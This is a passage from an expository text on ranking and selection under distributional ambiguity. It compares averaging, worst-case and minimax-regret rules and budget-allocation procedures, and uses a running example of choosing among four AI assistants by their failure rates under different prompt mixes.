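If the tester wrongly concludes that C is the best system under P1, C's preference probability rises to 1 and the tester still chooses C. Kim and colleagues prove that, under the recommended division, the winner's share of runs under distributions where it is not best falls to zero as the budget grows. The tester must still run the winner under those distributions occasionally so that the estimates eventually settle. Kim and colleagues prove this for a simplified version of the problem and give conditions under which it also holds for the original. C under P1 meets one of these conditions because it is the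 worst system there.

The drawback of this efficiency is that the tester uses almost no runs to measure how badly C does under P1, which is what the company would most want to know before releasing C. A company that adopts the rule should set aside some runs for that check.

Kim and colleagues tested their methods on 10 systems and 50 equally likely distributions, or 500 scenarios. The most probable best was the best system under nine distributions, so its preference probability was 0.18. The runner-up was best under six, which gave it a probability of 0.12. Over 10,000 repetitions, the probability of a wrong choice fell faster with their four algorithms than with an equal division of runs or an existing method designed to solve all the inner problems equally well, and the gap widened as the budget grew.

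The most direct algorithm did worse than the other three. It tended to stop testing the leading system under distributions where that system seemed to be behind, and so missed some under which it was best. With the winner's preference probability increased to 0.30, against 0.10 for each of the closest rivals, this algorithm did worse than even the existing method. A version that occasionally retests the leader under those distributions fixed the problem and had the lowest error. Despite the simplification in the theory, the rate R in the original problem was on average within about 2 per cent of the best achievable. With the stronger winner, the loss from the simplification was about 15 per cent.

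In the market simulation, a fifth algorithm did much better than the others by pooling results from similar levels of price sensitivity. Such pooling is possible only when the distributions have a natural order or distance between them, as these levels do. A list of unrelated usage mixes may have neither.

### Are the weights arbitrary?

Every rule so far needs someone to supply weights. Suppose a colleague puts 0.80 on P1 and 0.10 on each of the other mixes. With these weights, A has the best average, at 3.7 per cent against 4.4 for B. The company's choice between A and B would then depend on whose weights it adopts. Fan and colleagues describe averaging as neutral towards this kind of ambiguity and prefer to develop the worst-case rule, which needs no weights, but they do not claim that it is better.

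Chick acknowledges that the choice of a prior is controversial and gives the standard replies. The statistician Bruno de Finetti held that a prior expresses personal uncertainty, so two people may justifiably hold different ones. Leonard Savage proposed finding a person's weights by asking which bets they consider fair. Psychologists have since documented errors in such judgements and developed techniques to counter them. Chick also regards the ability to include prior knowledge as an advantage.

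Data can reduce the disagreement. After the pilot, in which 8 of 20 prompts concern code, the colleague's weights become about 0.45, 0.46 and 0.09, and B has the best average. C has the best average under the company's updated weights, so the two still disagree. If 40 of 100 prompts concern code, both put more than 99.9 per cent of the weight on P2 and pick C.

This reply assumes that there are data to collect. Chick notes that testers can learn some parameters from observations but have no data on others, such as the total market for a new product. How people will use an assistant a year after its release mostly belongs to the second group. Methods that rely only on data cannot help there, so the company must use judgement or a rule that needs no weights.

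Equal weights depend on how the tester describes the possibilities, so they are not a neutral default. Chick notes that being indifferent about a parameter's value is not the same as being indifferent about its logarithm. The same problem arises with a list of distributions. With equal weights on P1, P2 and P3, the most probable best is C. If the company replaces P1 with three slightly different versions and weights all five distributions equally, those versions have a total weight of 0.60, and the most probable best becomes A. B has the best average in both cases.

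Other defaults fail when there are several families to choose from. Statisticians often use a prior that spreads weight evenly over an unlimited range of parameter values. Such a prior does not add up to one, so multiplying it by any constant gives an equally valid version. The constant cancels out of Bayes' rule when there is only one family, but it remains when there are several, so the tester could give any family any posterior weight by changing that family's constant. Chick concludes that the tester needs a proper prior, one that adds up to one, within each family.

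A more serious problem arises when the true distribution is not on the list. As data accumulate, the posterior weight concentrates on the listed distribution closest to the truth, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions. Suppose the true mix is half P1 and half P2, so that 30 per cent of prompts concern code. If the company logs 1,000 prompts and finds 300 about code, it will put 99.8 per cent of the weight on P2 and pick C. But C fails on 7 per cent of prompts from the true mix, the worst rate of the four, while B fails on 4.5 per cent. The company could avoid this error by estimating the proportions of the three mixes instead of assuming that exactly one mix is true.

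Declining to set weights does not always avoid the problem either. Chick criticises the usual practice, in which the tester fits several distributions and treats the best-fitting one as certain, in effect giving it a weight of 1. The data often provide little support for such certainty, because goodness-of-fit tests reject hardly any candidates with few observations and all of them with many.

A company can also check how far the weights would have to move to change its choice. If P2 and P3 keep their ratio of 7 to 5, B has the best average for any weight on P1 between about 0.19 and 0.69. People whose weights on P1 range from 0.25 to 0.65 can therefore agree on B, but the colleague, at 0.80, would still choose A. The most probable best is less stable in this example, because it changes from C to A at a weight of 0.50 on P1, which is much closer to the company's 0.40 than either end of B's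 range.

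## Choosing by the worst plausible distribution

The company and the colleague who puts 0.80 on P1 disagree about the weights, but they may still agree on the list of plausible mixes. In *Robust Selection of the Best*, Fan, Hong and Zhang (2013) proposed a rule that needs only this list and so would avoid their dispute. The tester scores each system by its mean performance under whichever plausible distribution is least favourable to it, then picks the system with the best score. Researchers call the list the ambiguity set, the score the worst-case mean, and the method distributionally robust selection.

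For failure rates, where lower is better, the company looks for the system that attains

min_i max_j μ_i(P_j)

The worst-case means are 12 per cent for A, 7 for B, 10 for C and 6 for D, so the company picks D. The rule differs from testing every assistant on the hardest mix, because the least favourable mix is P3 for A and B but P1 for C. A company that tested only on P3, which has the highest average failure rate, would pick C.

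In their later paper, Fan and colleagues adapt the classical terms to this rule. A correct selection is now choosing the system with the best worst-case mean, and δ is the smallest difference between worst-case means worth detecting. To select correctly, the tester doesn't need to know which distribution is worst for each system, because the company will use the system and needs the distributions only to evaluate it.

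### The argument for caution

The case for the rule has four premises:

1. The evidence leaves several distributions plausible.
2. The evidence does not determine how much weight each of them deserves.
3. A reasonable person can choose without settling on weights.
4. A person who does so, and who dislikes not knowing the odds, should judge each system by its worst-case mean.

The surgeons' records support the claim that several distributions can be plausible, since they fit both the gamma and the lognormal family. The dispute between the company and its colleague illustrates that people may not agree on how to weight those distributions. A Bayesian can accept both points and still insist that each person has weights, which Savage's method would infer from the bets that person considers fair.

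Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, challenged this view with an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Given a choice between winning $100 if a red ball is drawn and winning $100 if a black one is drawn, most people bet on red. When the choice is between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" for the same prize, most choose "black or yellow". The first choice suggests that they think red is more likely than black, and the second suggests the opposite, since yellow wins under both of the later bets, so no set of probabilities fits both choices. Many people kept to their choices after Ellsberg pointed out the conflict, and Savage violated his own axioms when Ellsberg tested him.

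Someone who judges each bet by its worst-case mean would make both of these choices. A bet on red is worth $33 on average whatever the urn contains, but a bet on black is worth nothing if there are no black balls. "Black or yellow" is worth $67 whatever the urn contains, but "red or yellow" could be worth as little as $33.

Ellsberg's own conclusion was milder. People act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply, without actually expecting the worst. He proposed the score

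ρ × (mean under the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (worst-case mean)

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the person's confidence in the estimate. If the company uses its weighted averages as the best estimates, B scores better than D when ρ is above about 0.53, and D scores better when it is below. Ellsberg also considered the minority who preferred the unknown odds no less reasonable than the majority.

The fourth premise has a mathematical defence. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1989), started from conditions on a person's preferences and derived the rule from them. Most of the conditions are standard, such as ranking all options consistently. Two are distinctive:

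- **Certainty-independence.** If a person prefers one option to another, the preference survives when both are mixed in the same proportion with a fixed, certain reward. The classical theory demands this for mixing with any third option, certain or not.
- **Uncertainty aversion.** If a person is indifferent between two options, a random mixture of them is at least as good as either. In Ellsberg's urn, a person may be indifferent between betting on black and betting on yellow. Tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on gives a one-in-three chance of winning whatever the urn contains, and an uncertainty-averse person likes this at least as much as either bet.

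Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person satisfies the conditions exactly when they choose as if ranking each option by its lowest expected utility over a set of probability distributions. A worst-case chooser can therefore be as consistent as a Bayesian. But people who like unknown odds will reject the uncertainty aversion condition, and the theorem is not an argument for accepting it. The set in the theorem also comes from the person's own preferences, so the company cannot use the theorem to check whether P1, P2 and P3 are the right distributions to list.

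### A choice that is never the best

D ranks first under none of the three mixes, so the most-probable-best rule would disqualify it. A fails less often than D under P1, and C fails less often than D under P2 and P3, but the company has to choose before it knows which mix it faces. B, which has the best average, never ranks first either.

A more demanding test is whether any weights would give D the best average. If none did, the company could do better under every mix by choosing at random among the other assistants with suitable probabilities, and D would be indefensible. D passes this test, because with a weight of 0.25 on P1 and 0.75 on P3 it averages 6 per cent, while B and C each average 6.25. However, D can have the best average only if P3 has a weight of about 0.62 or more, and the company gives it 0.25. If the company picks D, it acts as if P3 were at least about two and a half times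 as likely as it believes.

In return, the company gets a limit on the failure rate that doesn't depend on how the mixes are weighted. If it has promised a customer a failure rate of at most 6.5 per cent, only D meets that promise under all three mixes. The limit also holds for every blend of the three, because the failure rate under a blend cannot exceed the highest of the three rates. If the true mix is half P1 and half P2, D fails on 6 per cent of prompts and B on only 4.5 per cent, but the company could not rely on B to stay within the limit under P3.

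### Where the list comes from

In simulation work, analysts usually build an ambiguity set starting with software they already use. They fit several families of distributions to the data, test each fitted distribution and keep those the test does not reject. Fan and colleagues use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the share of observations below any value and the share the fitted distribution predicts. They reject a distribution if the gap is too large at the 5 per cent significance level. *Sequential Additivity in Distributionally Robust Ranking and Selection* (Li, Wan and Hong, 2025) describes the same construction.

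This method is more cautious when data are scarce. With few observations, the test rejects few candidates, so the set is large and the worst case strongly affects the choice. As data accumulate, the test eliminates the wrong families. If the true family is among the candidates, the set shrinks towards the true distribution and the rule becomes ordinary selection. If the true family is missing, the test will reject every candidate given a large enough sample, leaving the set empty.

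The set also includes each family only once, with its parameters fixed at their estimated values, although other values might fit the data almost as well. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they omit this parameter uncertainty and that they treat the set as fixed, even though a different sample would have produced a different set. *Nonparametric Robust Comparison of Solutions under Input Uncertainty* (Gonzalez-Hodar, Milz and Song, 2025) instead defines the set by its distance from the data.

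A more basic limitation is that a goodness-of-fit test compares a candidate distribution with past data and gives no information about the future. Suppose the company logs 1,000 prompts and 400 concern code. About 200 would concern code under P1 and about 600 under P3, so a test would reject both. Only P2 would remain in the set, and the company would pick C. If users later asked for less help with code and the mix became P1, C would fail on 10 per cent of prompts, more than any other assistant. To guard against such a change, the company must use judgement to add distributions, including some that past data contradict.

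### A queue whose customers give up

Fan and colleagues tested the rule on a service centre that must decide how many servers to employ, from 1 to 10. On average, ten customers arrive per unit of time, each needs one unit of service, and a waiting customer gives up after five units. The cost to be minimised is

4 × ln(1/(1 − p)) + 2 × (average wait) + (number of servers)

where p is the share of customers who give up, and the average wait covers only those who stay.

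The manager knows the distributions of arrivals and patience but has to infer the distribution of service times from 50 or 500 observations. The true distribution is lognormal, with the standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, set to 1, 2 or 3. Raising σ from 1 to 3 increases the standard deviation of service times from 1.3 to 90 times their mean.

In each of 1,000 repetitions, Fan and colleagues drew a new sample, fitted lognormal, gamma and Weibull distributions to it, and kept those that passed the test. They then compared a robust manager, who chose the staffing level with the lowest worst-case mean cost over the remaining distributions, with one who followed common practice and treated the best-fitting distribution as the truth. They calculated the cost of both choices under the true distribution. The table gives the average differences as a percentage of the cost of the robust choice.

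| Observations | σ | Extra cost of using the best fit | Extra cost when the best fit is the wrong family | Saving from knowing the true distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 1.72 |
| 50 | 2 | 1.64 | 9.05 | 3.55 |
| 50 | 3 | 5.32 | 31.28 | 7.35 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.00 | did not occur | 0.40 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.02 | did not occur | 0.71 |
| 500 | 3 | 0.07 | did not occur | 1.36 |

With 50 observations and the most variable service times, choosing by the best-fitting distribution costs 5.3 per cent more on average than the robust choice. Fan and colleagues found it somewhat surprising that a cautious rule also lowered the average cost. The wrong family fits best in 17.3 per cent of samples, and in those samples the best-fit choice costs 31.28 per cent more. Multiplying the two figures gives about 5.4 per cent, so these samples account for practically the whole difference. In the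 other samples, the two choices must therefore cost roughly the same.

With 500 observations, the two managers do equally well because the test nearly always rejects the gamma and Weibull distributions. The set then usually contains only the lognormal distribution, so both managers solve the same problem.

The experiment favoured the rule in one respect, since the ambiguity set always contained the true family. A test at the 5 per cent level should reject a true distribution about 50 times in 1,000, but this one never rejected the lognormal. This is probably because the parameters were estimated from the sample being tested, which makes a candidate appear to fit better than it should. The results are evidence against ignoring the uncertainty, but they do not show whether the worst case is a better guide than an average, because Fan and colleagues did not include a manager who averages over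 the surviving distributions.

### An operating room with four doctors

The second study uses real operation times from the Chinese hospital mentioned earlier. Four obstetricians each perform one caesarean section in the same operating room, and the planner has to choose among the 24 possible sequences. If an operation overruns, the next one starts late. Each unit of waiting time adds a penalty of 1, and each unit of overtime at the end adds 0.5.

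Fan and colleagues used two groups of four doctors. Doctors in the first group had between 68 and 138 operations each on record for 2014, and those in the second had between 54 and 66. Nobody knows the true distribution of a real doctor's operation times, so they treated the full record as the truth. The planner saw only a random 20, 50 or 80 per cent of it, or between 11 and 110 operations per doctor.

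The planner fitted six families of distributions to each doctor's times, and typically three or four survived the test. Since any surviving distribution for one doctor could occur with any for the others, the ambiguity set usually contained between 100 and 200 combinations. Fan and colleagues compared the robust choice with three rival methods over 1,000 repetitions:

- **Best fit** uses the best-fitting distribution for each doctor.
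- **Empirical** draws operation times directly from the observed sample.
- **Order of variance** schedules the doctor with the least variable times first and the most variable last.

The robust choice had the lowest average cost and the lowest costs on bad days, and its average cost varied least between samples. Ordering by variance came second except when the planner saw 80 per cent of the first group's records, but the 70th or 80th percentile of its daily costs could be over 10 per cent higher than for the robust choice.

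Ordering by variance is also a worst-case method. Mak, Rong and Zhang proved in 2015 that it gives the best sequence when the ambiguity set contains every distribution with the given means and variances. Fan and colleagues suggest that it did worse because it uses only the mean and variance of each doctor's times and treats these as known, although estimates from a small sample can be inaccurate. Two planners who both prepare for the worst case can therefore reach different decisions if they define the ambiguity set differently.

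The planner in this study sampled from the same record that later served as the truth. The results therefore show how well the rule performs with small samples, but not how well it would perform if the doctors' operation times changed the following year.

### Objections to the worst case

One objection to the rule is that it can accept much higher failure rates under some distributions for a slightly better worst case. Suppose a fifth assistant failed on 1 per cent of prompts under P1 and P2 and on 6.1 per cent under P3. The company would still pick D, even though D's failure rate is only 0.1 points lower in the worst case and is 5 points higher under P1 and P2. With an indifference zone of δ = 0.5 points, both assistants count as good selections, so the company can choose the new one for its better average.

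If the new assistant failed on 7 per cent under P3, the difference would exceed δ and this solution would no longer work. A company using Ellsberg's score would still choose the new assistant if ρ, its confidence in its weights, was above about 0.22. But requiring some confidence in the weights brings back part of the dispute that the worst-case rule avoids.

The queue study suggests that guarding against the worst distribution can require little sacrifice, but all the distributions in that study had to fit the same sample, which limited how much they could differ. A company's guesses about future users aren't limited in this way, and the more widely they differ, the more the company may have to give up to guard against the worst one.

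A second objection is that whoever writes the list controls the choice. Suppose the colleague adds a mix on which A fails on 3 per cent of prompts, B on 6, C on 5 and D on 9. D's worst-case mean rises to 9, and the company switches to B, whose worst-case mean is still 7. The company switches whether the new mix has a 30 per cent or a 1 per cent chance of being the true one. Under the average rule, a mix with a weight of 0.01 would hardly affect the scores.

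Averaging depends on the list too, because it gives no weight to anything left out. The worst-case rule is also less sensitive to some changes to the list. Splitting P1 into three slightly different versions, which changed the most probable best under equal weights, barely affects any worst-case mean. Adding a blend of P1 and P2 does not change the worst-case failure rates. The company therefore only has to agree on which extremes to include. It can do this before anyone sees the test results and record a reason for each entry, so that nobody can add a mix just to eliminate a particular assistant.

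The most serious objection is that a single extreme distribution can determine the choice. Suppose someone adds a mix of garbled prompts that every assistant handles badly, with failure rates of 40 per cent for A, 42 for B, 41 for C and 43 for D. These rates become the four worst-case means, so the company picks A. The results under P1, P2 and P3 no longer affect the choice, even though A has the worst average of the four over those mixes. A now ranks above D because of a three-point lead on garbled prompts, despite trailing D by six points under P3.

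Fan and colleagues recommend two checks that would expose this problem: comparing the robust choice with the choice based on the best-fitting distribution, and looking at how the robust choice performs under several distributions in the set. The company would then see that A fails 12 per cent of the time under P3 and could ask whether the garbled prompts belong on the list. If they do, the company would still have to decide what to do, and the checks don't help with that.

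### Minimax regret

The garbled prompts dominate the choice because they are hard for every assistant, and the company cannot avoid that difficulty by choosing differently. Savage proposed a variant of the worst-case rule in 1951 that removes this shared difficulty. The regret of system i under P_j is the gap between its performance and that of the best system under the same distribution:

regret = μ_i(P_j) − min_l μ_l(P_j)

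The minimax regret rule selects the system with the smallest maximum regret. For the original three mixes, the regrets in percentage points are as follows.

| System | P1 | P2 | P3 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The company picks B, which is never more than 2 points worse than the best available assistant. D can be 4 points worse, because it fails on a steady 6 per cent of prompts, while A fails on only 2 per cent under P1. Adding the garbled prompts does not change the choice, because B's regret on them is 2 points, so its maximum regret stays at 2.

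Regret is the better measure when the company's loss depends on how its choice compares with the best alternative, as it might if competitors are free to choose A or C. It is less suitable when the company must meet a fixed limit. If a customer has been promised a failure rate of at most 6.5 per cent, B's 7 per cent under P3 breaks that promise, even though it is close to the best available.

A weakness of the rule is that a new candidate can reorder the existing ones. Suppose a supplier offers a specialist assistant, E, that fails on 1 per cent of prompts under P3 but on 15 per cent under P1 and P2. E's maximum regret is 13 points, so the company will not choose it. But E has the lowest failure rate under P3, which raises B's regret there to 6 points and D's to 5. D now has the smallest maximum regret, so the company switches from B to D because of an assistant it will not use. Adding E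 could not have changed the order of B and D under the worst-case rule or the average rule.

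## How many runs a worst-case choice needs

The tester doesn't need a good estimate for all km scenarios to apply the worst-case rule, because most of them have little bearing on the choice. The number that do matter grows with k + m. The company has only 12 scenarios in total, but the operating-room study, with 24 sequences and 150 combinations of distributions, has 3,600, while its k + m is only 174.

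### A two-stage procedure

The simpler of two procedures that Fan and colleagues developed for the worst-case rule has three steps:

1. The tester runs every scenario n₀ times. For each pair of scenarios, the tester computes S², the sample variance of the difference between their results.
2. The tester calculates h²S²/(δ/2)² for every pair and takes the largest value as N. Every scenario then gets further runs until it has N in total.
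3. The tester averages the results for each scenario, finds each system's worst average, and picks the system whose worst average is best.

The constant h is the value that a draw from Student's t distribution with n₀ − 1 degrees of freedom exceeds with probability β. Here β is the chance of error that the tester allows in each comparison.

The formula contains δ/2 because the tester can make mistakes both in estimating each system's worst case and in comparing the systems. Each step gets its own tolerance, and the two tolerances must add up to δ. The smaller tolerance determines the number of runs, so an equal split needs the fewest, although that is still four times as many as the full δ would need.

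### Why only k + m − 2 comparisons matter

The tester still has to decide how small β must be. Let b be the best system and w the distribution that is truly worst for it. The obvious approach is to compare b's result under w with the results of all the other km − 1 scenarios. The chance that at least one comparison goes wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances, so the tester would set β = α/(km − 1) to keep the total at or below α.

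Fan and colleagues proved that a much shorter list of comparisons is enough. With failure rates, where higher is worse, the tester picks b if two things hold:

- **Within the best system**, no other distribution gives b an average that exceeds its average under w by δ/2 or more. This takes m − 1 comparisons.
- **Between systems**, each rival's average under its own worst distribution exceeds b's average under w by more than δ/2. This takes k − 1 comparisons.

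If both hold, b's highest average is less than δ/2 above its average under w, while every rival has at least one average further above that value. A rival's other scenarios can be ignored because errors there cannot help the rival. The tester looks only at the highest average, so an unusually low average in another scenario changes nothing, and an unusually high one makes the rival look worse. Rivals within δ of the best need no comparison because choosing one of them counts as a good selection.

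The list therefore has k + m − 2 comparisons, and β can be α/(k + m − 2). The company needs 5 comparisons instead of 11, so with a 95 per cent target, each may go wrong 1 per cent of the time. D fails equally often under every mix, so any of the three can count as its worst mix. If the company picks P1, it compares D under P1 with D under P2, D under P3, A under P3, B under P3 and C under P1.

Suppose that δ is 1 percentage point and that all runs are independent. A failure rate p has a variance of p(1 − p) per run, so the most variable pair is A under P3 and C under P1:

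S² = 0.12 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.1956

With 1,000 runs per scenario in the first stage, h is about 2.33, and

N = 2.33² × 0.1956 / 0.005² ≈ 42,000

The company needs about 42,000 runs for each of the 12 scenarios, or about 510,000 in total. B's worst case is exactly 1 point higher than D's, so B would still count as a good selection. To rule B out, the company would have to set δ slightly below 1, which hardly changes the number of runs.

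With 11 comparisons, h would be about 2.61 and N about 53,000, a quarter more. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, the longer list required 50 to 90 per cent more runs. Their problems were mostly larger, and their first stage had only 10 runs per scenario, which makes h rise faster as β shrinks. A first stage that short would not suit the company, because A fails on only 2 per cent of prompts under P1. About 82 per cent of the time, 10 runs would include no failures, and the estimated variance would be zero.

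The procedure is also very conservative. By a normal approximation, about 5,000 runs per scenario would put D ahead of the other three 95 per cent of the time, which is an eighth of the number the formula gives. Fan and colleagues found the procedure similarly conservative for the queue whose customers give up. They set a target of 95 per cent and repeated the selection for many ambiguity sets, each fitted to a different sample of service times. The proportion of correct selections was never below 99.2 per cent, and its median was 99.9 per cent.

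The shorter list of comparisons makes h smaller, but the tester still runs all km scenarios equally often. To cut the number of runs by more, the tester has to stop running some scenarios.

### Dropping scenarios early

Fan and colleagues' second procedure is sequential. After a first batch of runs, the tester repeats three steps:

1. For each remaining system, drop any distribution that is clearly less harmful to it than another.
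2. Drop any system whose worst case is clearly worse than another system's, along with all its scenarios.
3. Stop if one system is left or if all the remaining systems are within δ of each other. Otherwise, run each remaining scenario once more.

A tester who looks at the results after every run has many chances to be misled, so "clearly" has to mean more than it would for a single look. After n runs of two scenarios, let t = n/S². The tester treats the difference between the two averages as clear when it exceeds

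√([c + ln(t + 1)](t + 1)) / t

where c = −2 ln(2β). To drop a whole system, the tester needs a gap larger than the sum of two such margins. One covers the comparison between the systems, and the other covers doubt about which of the failing system's remaining distributions is the worst.

By a rough calculation that takes every average to equal the true failure rate, the company would need about 80,000 runs in total, less than a sixth of the two-stage figure. It would drop C after about 1,700 runs per remaining scenario, A after about 3,000, and B, whose worst case is closest to D's, after about 16,000. The total assumes that the company measures failure rates in percentage points. If it recorded them as fractions between 0 and 1, the total would be about 124,000, because the margin depends on the units.

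A simpler sequential method would find the worst distribution for each system before comparing the systems, but it would waste many runs on systems that were already clearly losing. Fan and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial problems with a target of 95 per cent. In the tied problems below, all rivals have the same mean under every distribution, and in the spread-out problems the means differ in regular steps. In both, the best worst-case mean leads the next by 0.5.

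| Problem | δ | Average runs, worst cases first | Average runs, Fan and colleagues' procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 systems, 10 distributions, tied | 0.25 | 882,000 | 210,000 |
| 30 systems, 10 distributions, tied | 0.10 | 5,960,000 | 210,000 |
| 10 systems, 5 distributions, spread out | 0.25 | 29,000 | 3,940 |
| 10 systems, 40 distributions, spread out | 0.25 | 287,000 | 9,040 |

When distributions are tied, a tester who insists on finding the worst one must continue until the stopping rule based on δ is met, which takes much longer if δ is small. With Fan and colleagues' procedure, reducing δ below the true lead adds almost no runs, because the tester usually stops when only one system is left. A tester who does not know the size of the lead can therefore set a very small δ and need few extra runs. With the two-stage procedure, the number of runs grows in proportion to 1/δ². Fan and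 colleagues' procedure loses its advantage over the simpler sequential method in one case, when the distributions are tied and δ equals the true lead.

The sequential procedure cannot use the shorter list of comparisons. That list assumes that each rival's worst scenario stays in the test, but the tester might drop it early after some lucky results. The rival would then look better than it is and be harder to eliminate. To prevent this, the tester must control k(m − 1) comparisons within systems and k − 1 between them, again a total of km − 1. Wan, Li and Hong (2024), in *New Additive OCBA Procedures for Robust Ranking and Selection*, attribute the problem to designing the procedure to eliminate scenarios through pairwise comparisons.

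The sequential procedure also has a weaker guarantee than the two-stage procedure, whose guarantee holds exactly for normally distributed results. Fan and colleagues proved only that the sequential guarantee holds in the limit, as the target approaches 100 per cent and the first batch grows. In the queue test, however, the proportion of correct selections never fell below 95.1 per cent, and its median was 99.1 per cent.

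### Dividing a fixed budget

If the company can do only a limited number of runs, it needs a rule for dividing them among the scenarios. In *Optimal Computing Budget Allocation with Input Uncertainty* (2016), Gao, Xiao and colleagues derived one by minimising an upper bound on the chance of a wrong selection. They published a fuller version in 2017. The bound involves only k + m − 1 scenarios: the best system under all m distributions, and each other system under its worst distribution. The remaining scenarios get a negligible share of the runs as the budget grows.

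Two conditions determine how the budget is split among these scenarios. First, the sum of a²/σ² over the best system's scenarios must equal the same sum over the rivals' scenarios, where a is a scenario's share of the budget and σ² is its variance. Second, the tester must be able to rule out all rivals equally quickly, with speed measured as in Kim and colleagues' quantity G. This speed must also be equal for all the best system's scenarios when each is compared with the rival that is hardest to rule out.

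For the company, these conditions give the following division.

| Scenario | Share of the budget |
|---|---|
| D under P1, P2 and P3 | 20% each |
| B under P3 | 38% |
| C under P1 | 1.3% |
| A under P3 | 0.7% |
| The other six scenarios | 0% |

B gets far more runs than A or C because its worst case is only one point from D's. With this division, the company would need roughly 25,000 runs in total to pick D 95 per cent of the time, compared with about 60,000 if it divided them equally among the 12 scenarios.

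The company would have to know the failure rates to calculate these shares. Gao and colleagues therefore start with 20 runs per scenario, estimate the shares from the results, divide another 20 runs by those shares and update the estimates. They tested this rule on problems with 5 or 10 systems and 3 to 10 distributions. For each problem, they ran an indifference-zone procedure with a 95 per cent target, then gave the same average number of runs to their own rule and to an equal division. Their rule did best on every problem. In the problem where the equal division did worst, with 10 systems, 10 distributions and about 7,660 runs, their rule almost always picked the right system, compared with 99 per cent of the time for the indifference-zone procedure and 88 per cent for the equal division.

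Several other rules exist for the same setting. Xiao and Wei (2023), in *Efficient Dynamic Allocation Policy for Robust Ranking and Selection under Stochastic Control*, use a Bayesian rule that looks one step ahead to decide where the next runs should go. Wan, Hong and Fan (2023), in *Upper-Confidence-Bound Procedure for Robust Selection of the Best*, adapt a method from research on bandit problems, in which a gambler chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts. Before each run, the tester makes two choices:

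- **The distribution.** For each system, take the distribution with the highest value of average + σ√(2 ln n_i / n_ij). Here n_i is the number of runs the system has had and n_ij the number it has had under that distribution.
- **The system.** Among the resulting k scenarios, run the one with the lowest value of average − σ√(2n* / n_ij), where n* is the total number of runs given to scenarios of this kind.

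Both formulas favour scenarios that have had few runs. A gambler would use the logarithm of n* in the second formula, because every play on a poor machine costs money. Only the final choice counts in selection, so the tester can explore more, and Wan and colleagues removed the logarithm.

Wan and colleagues compared their procedure with Gao and colleagues' rule on problems where the best system had a worst-case mean of 1 and every other system had a worst-case mean of 3, with a standard deviation of about 8. Gao and colleagues' rule did better with small budgets, but Wan and colleagues' procedure overtook it at about 1,500 runs. With more runs, Wan and colleagues' procedure picked the best system nearly 100 per cent of the time, while Gao and colleagues' rule levelled off at about 80 per cent.

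Bandit researchers had already studied the worst-case problem as a two-player game. *Maximin Action Identification* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Koolen, 2016) considers a player who wants the move with the best outcome after the opponent's strongest reply. The player can learn only by sampling random outcomes for chosen pairs of moves and replies. Moves correspond to systems and replies to distributions. The paper gives two algorithms for the fixed-confidence setting, one that eliminates moves and one that uses upper and lower confidence bounds to decide what to sample. The player expects the worst case because a competent opponent will choose the most damaging reply, whereas the company prepares for the least favourable mix of prompts as a precaution, since nobody chooses the mix to hurt it.

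### The fewest scenarios a tester can rely on

Gao and colleagues' calculation suggests that k + m − 1 scenarios are enough when the tester knows the means. Li and colleagues studied to what extent a tester who does not know the means can ignore the other scenarios. They first proved a lower limit for consistent procedures, those whose probability of correct selection approaches 1 as the budget grows without limit. Such a procedure must keep running at least k + m − 1 scenarios for as long as the budget lasts, including the best system under all m distributions and each rival under at least one.

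The proof considers what would happen if the company stopped testing D under one mix. Suppose it ran D under P2 only 1,000 times, however large its budget, and saw 60 failures. D's true failure rate under P2 might still be 8 per cent, which would make B the better choice. So few failures would be unlikely at that rate but possible, and no number of runs elsewhere could remove that possibility. The company must therefore keep testing D under every mix, because a bad result under any one of them could make another system the better choice.

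A rival needs fewer runs because one bad mix is enough to rule it out. For example, A can be the best choice only if its failure rates under both P2 and P3 are much lower than they seem. If the company keeps running A under P2 and the failure rate stays at about 9 per cent, A cannot be the best choice, whatever its failure rate under P3.

### Additive allocation, round by round

Li and colleagues then showed that a simple procedure reaches this limit exactly. They call it additive allocation. The tester starts by running every scenario once, and each later round has three steps:

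1. For each system, find the distribution with the worst average so far. The system whose worst average is best becomes the current leader.
2. Run the leader once under every distribution.
3. Run each other system once, under the distribution that currently looks worst for it.

Each round takes k + m − 1 runs, which is six for the company. When the averages are close to the true failure rates, the company runs D under all three mixes, A and B under P3, and C under P1. At the end, the tester picks the system that led in the most rounds.

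The tester always acts on the current averages, but the second and third steps correct opposite errors in them. Suppose lucky results have given B an average of 5 per cent under every mix, while unlucky results have given D an average of 9 per cent under P2. B is now the leader, so in the second step the company runs it under all three mixes, and its average under P3 rises towards the true 7 per cent. Without this step, the company might never test B under P3 again. In the third step, the company keeps running D under P2, because that mix looks worst for it, and the average falls towards 6 per cent. The company would otherwise have no further results to correct its view of D.

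This correction limits the number of rounds in which the wrong system can lead. A line at, say, 6.5 per cent separates the best two worst-case means. As the runs accumulate, each average eventually settles on the same side of the line as its true mean. D is safe once its averages under all three mixes have settled below the line, and a rival is out of contention once any one of its averages has settled above it. Li and colleagues proved that the number of rounds with the wrong leader can never exceed the total number of runs needed to make D safe and put every rival out of contention. If the company completes more than twice that many rounds, D will have led in most of them.

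From this they derived an upper bound on the probability of a wrong selection. If z is the position of the line and b the best system, the bound is

Σ_i 2^(M_i) exp(−r Σ_j (μ_ij − z)² / 2σ_ij²) + Σ_j 2 exp(−r (z − μ_bj)² / 2σ_bj²)

The first part sums over the rivals and, for each rival i, includes only the M_i distributions under which its mean is above the line. The second part covers every distribution for the best system. The number r is roughly N / [2(k + m − 1)²], where N is now the total budget, so the bound shrinks exponentially as the budget grows. According to Li and colleagues, it is the first such bound for a sequential procedure under the worst-case rule.

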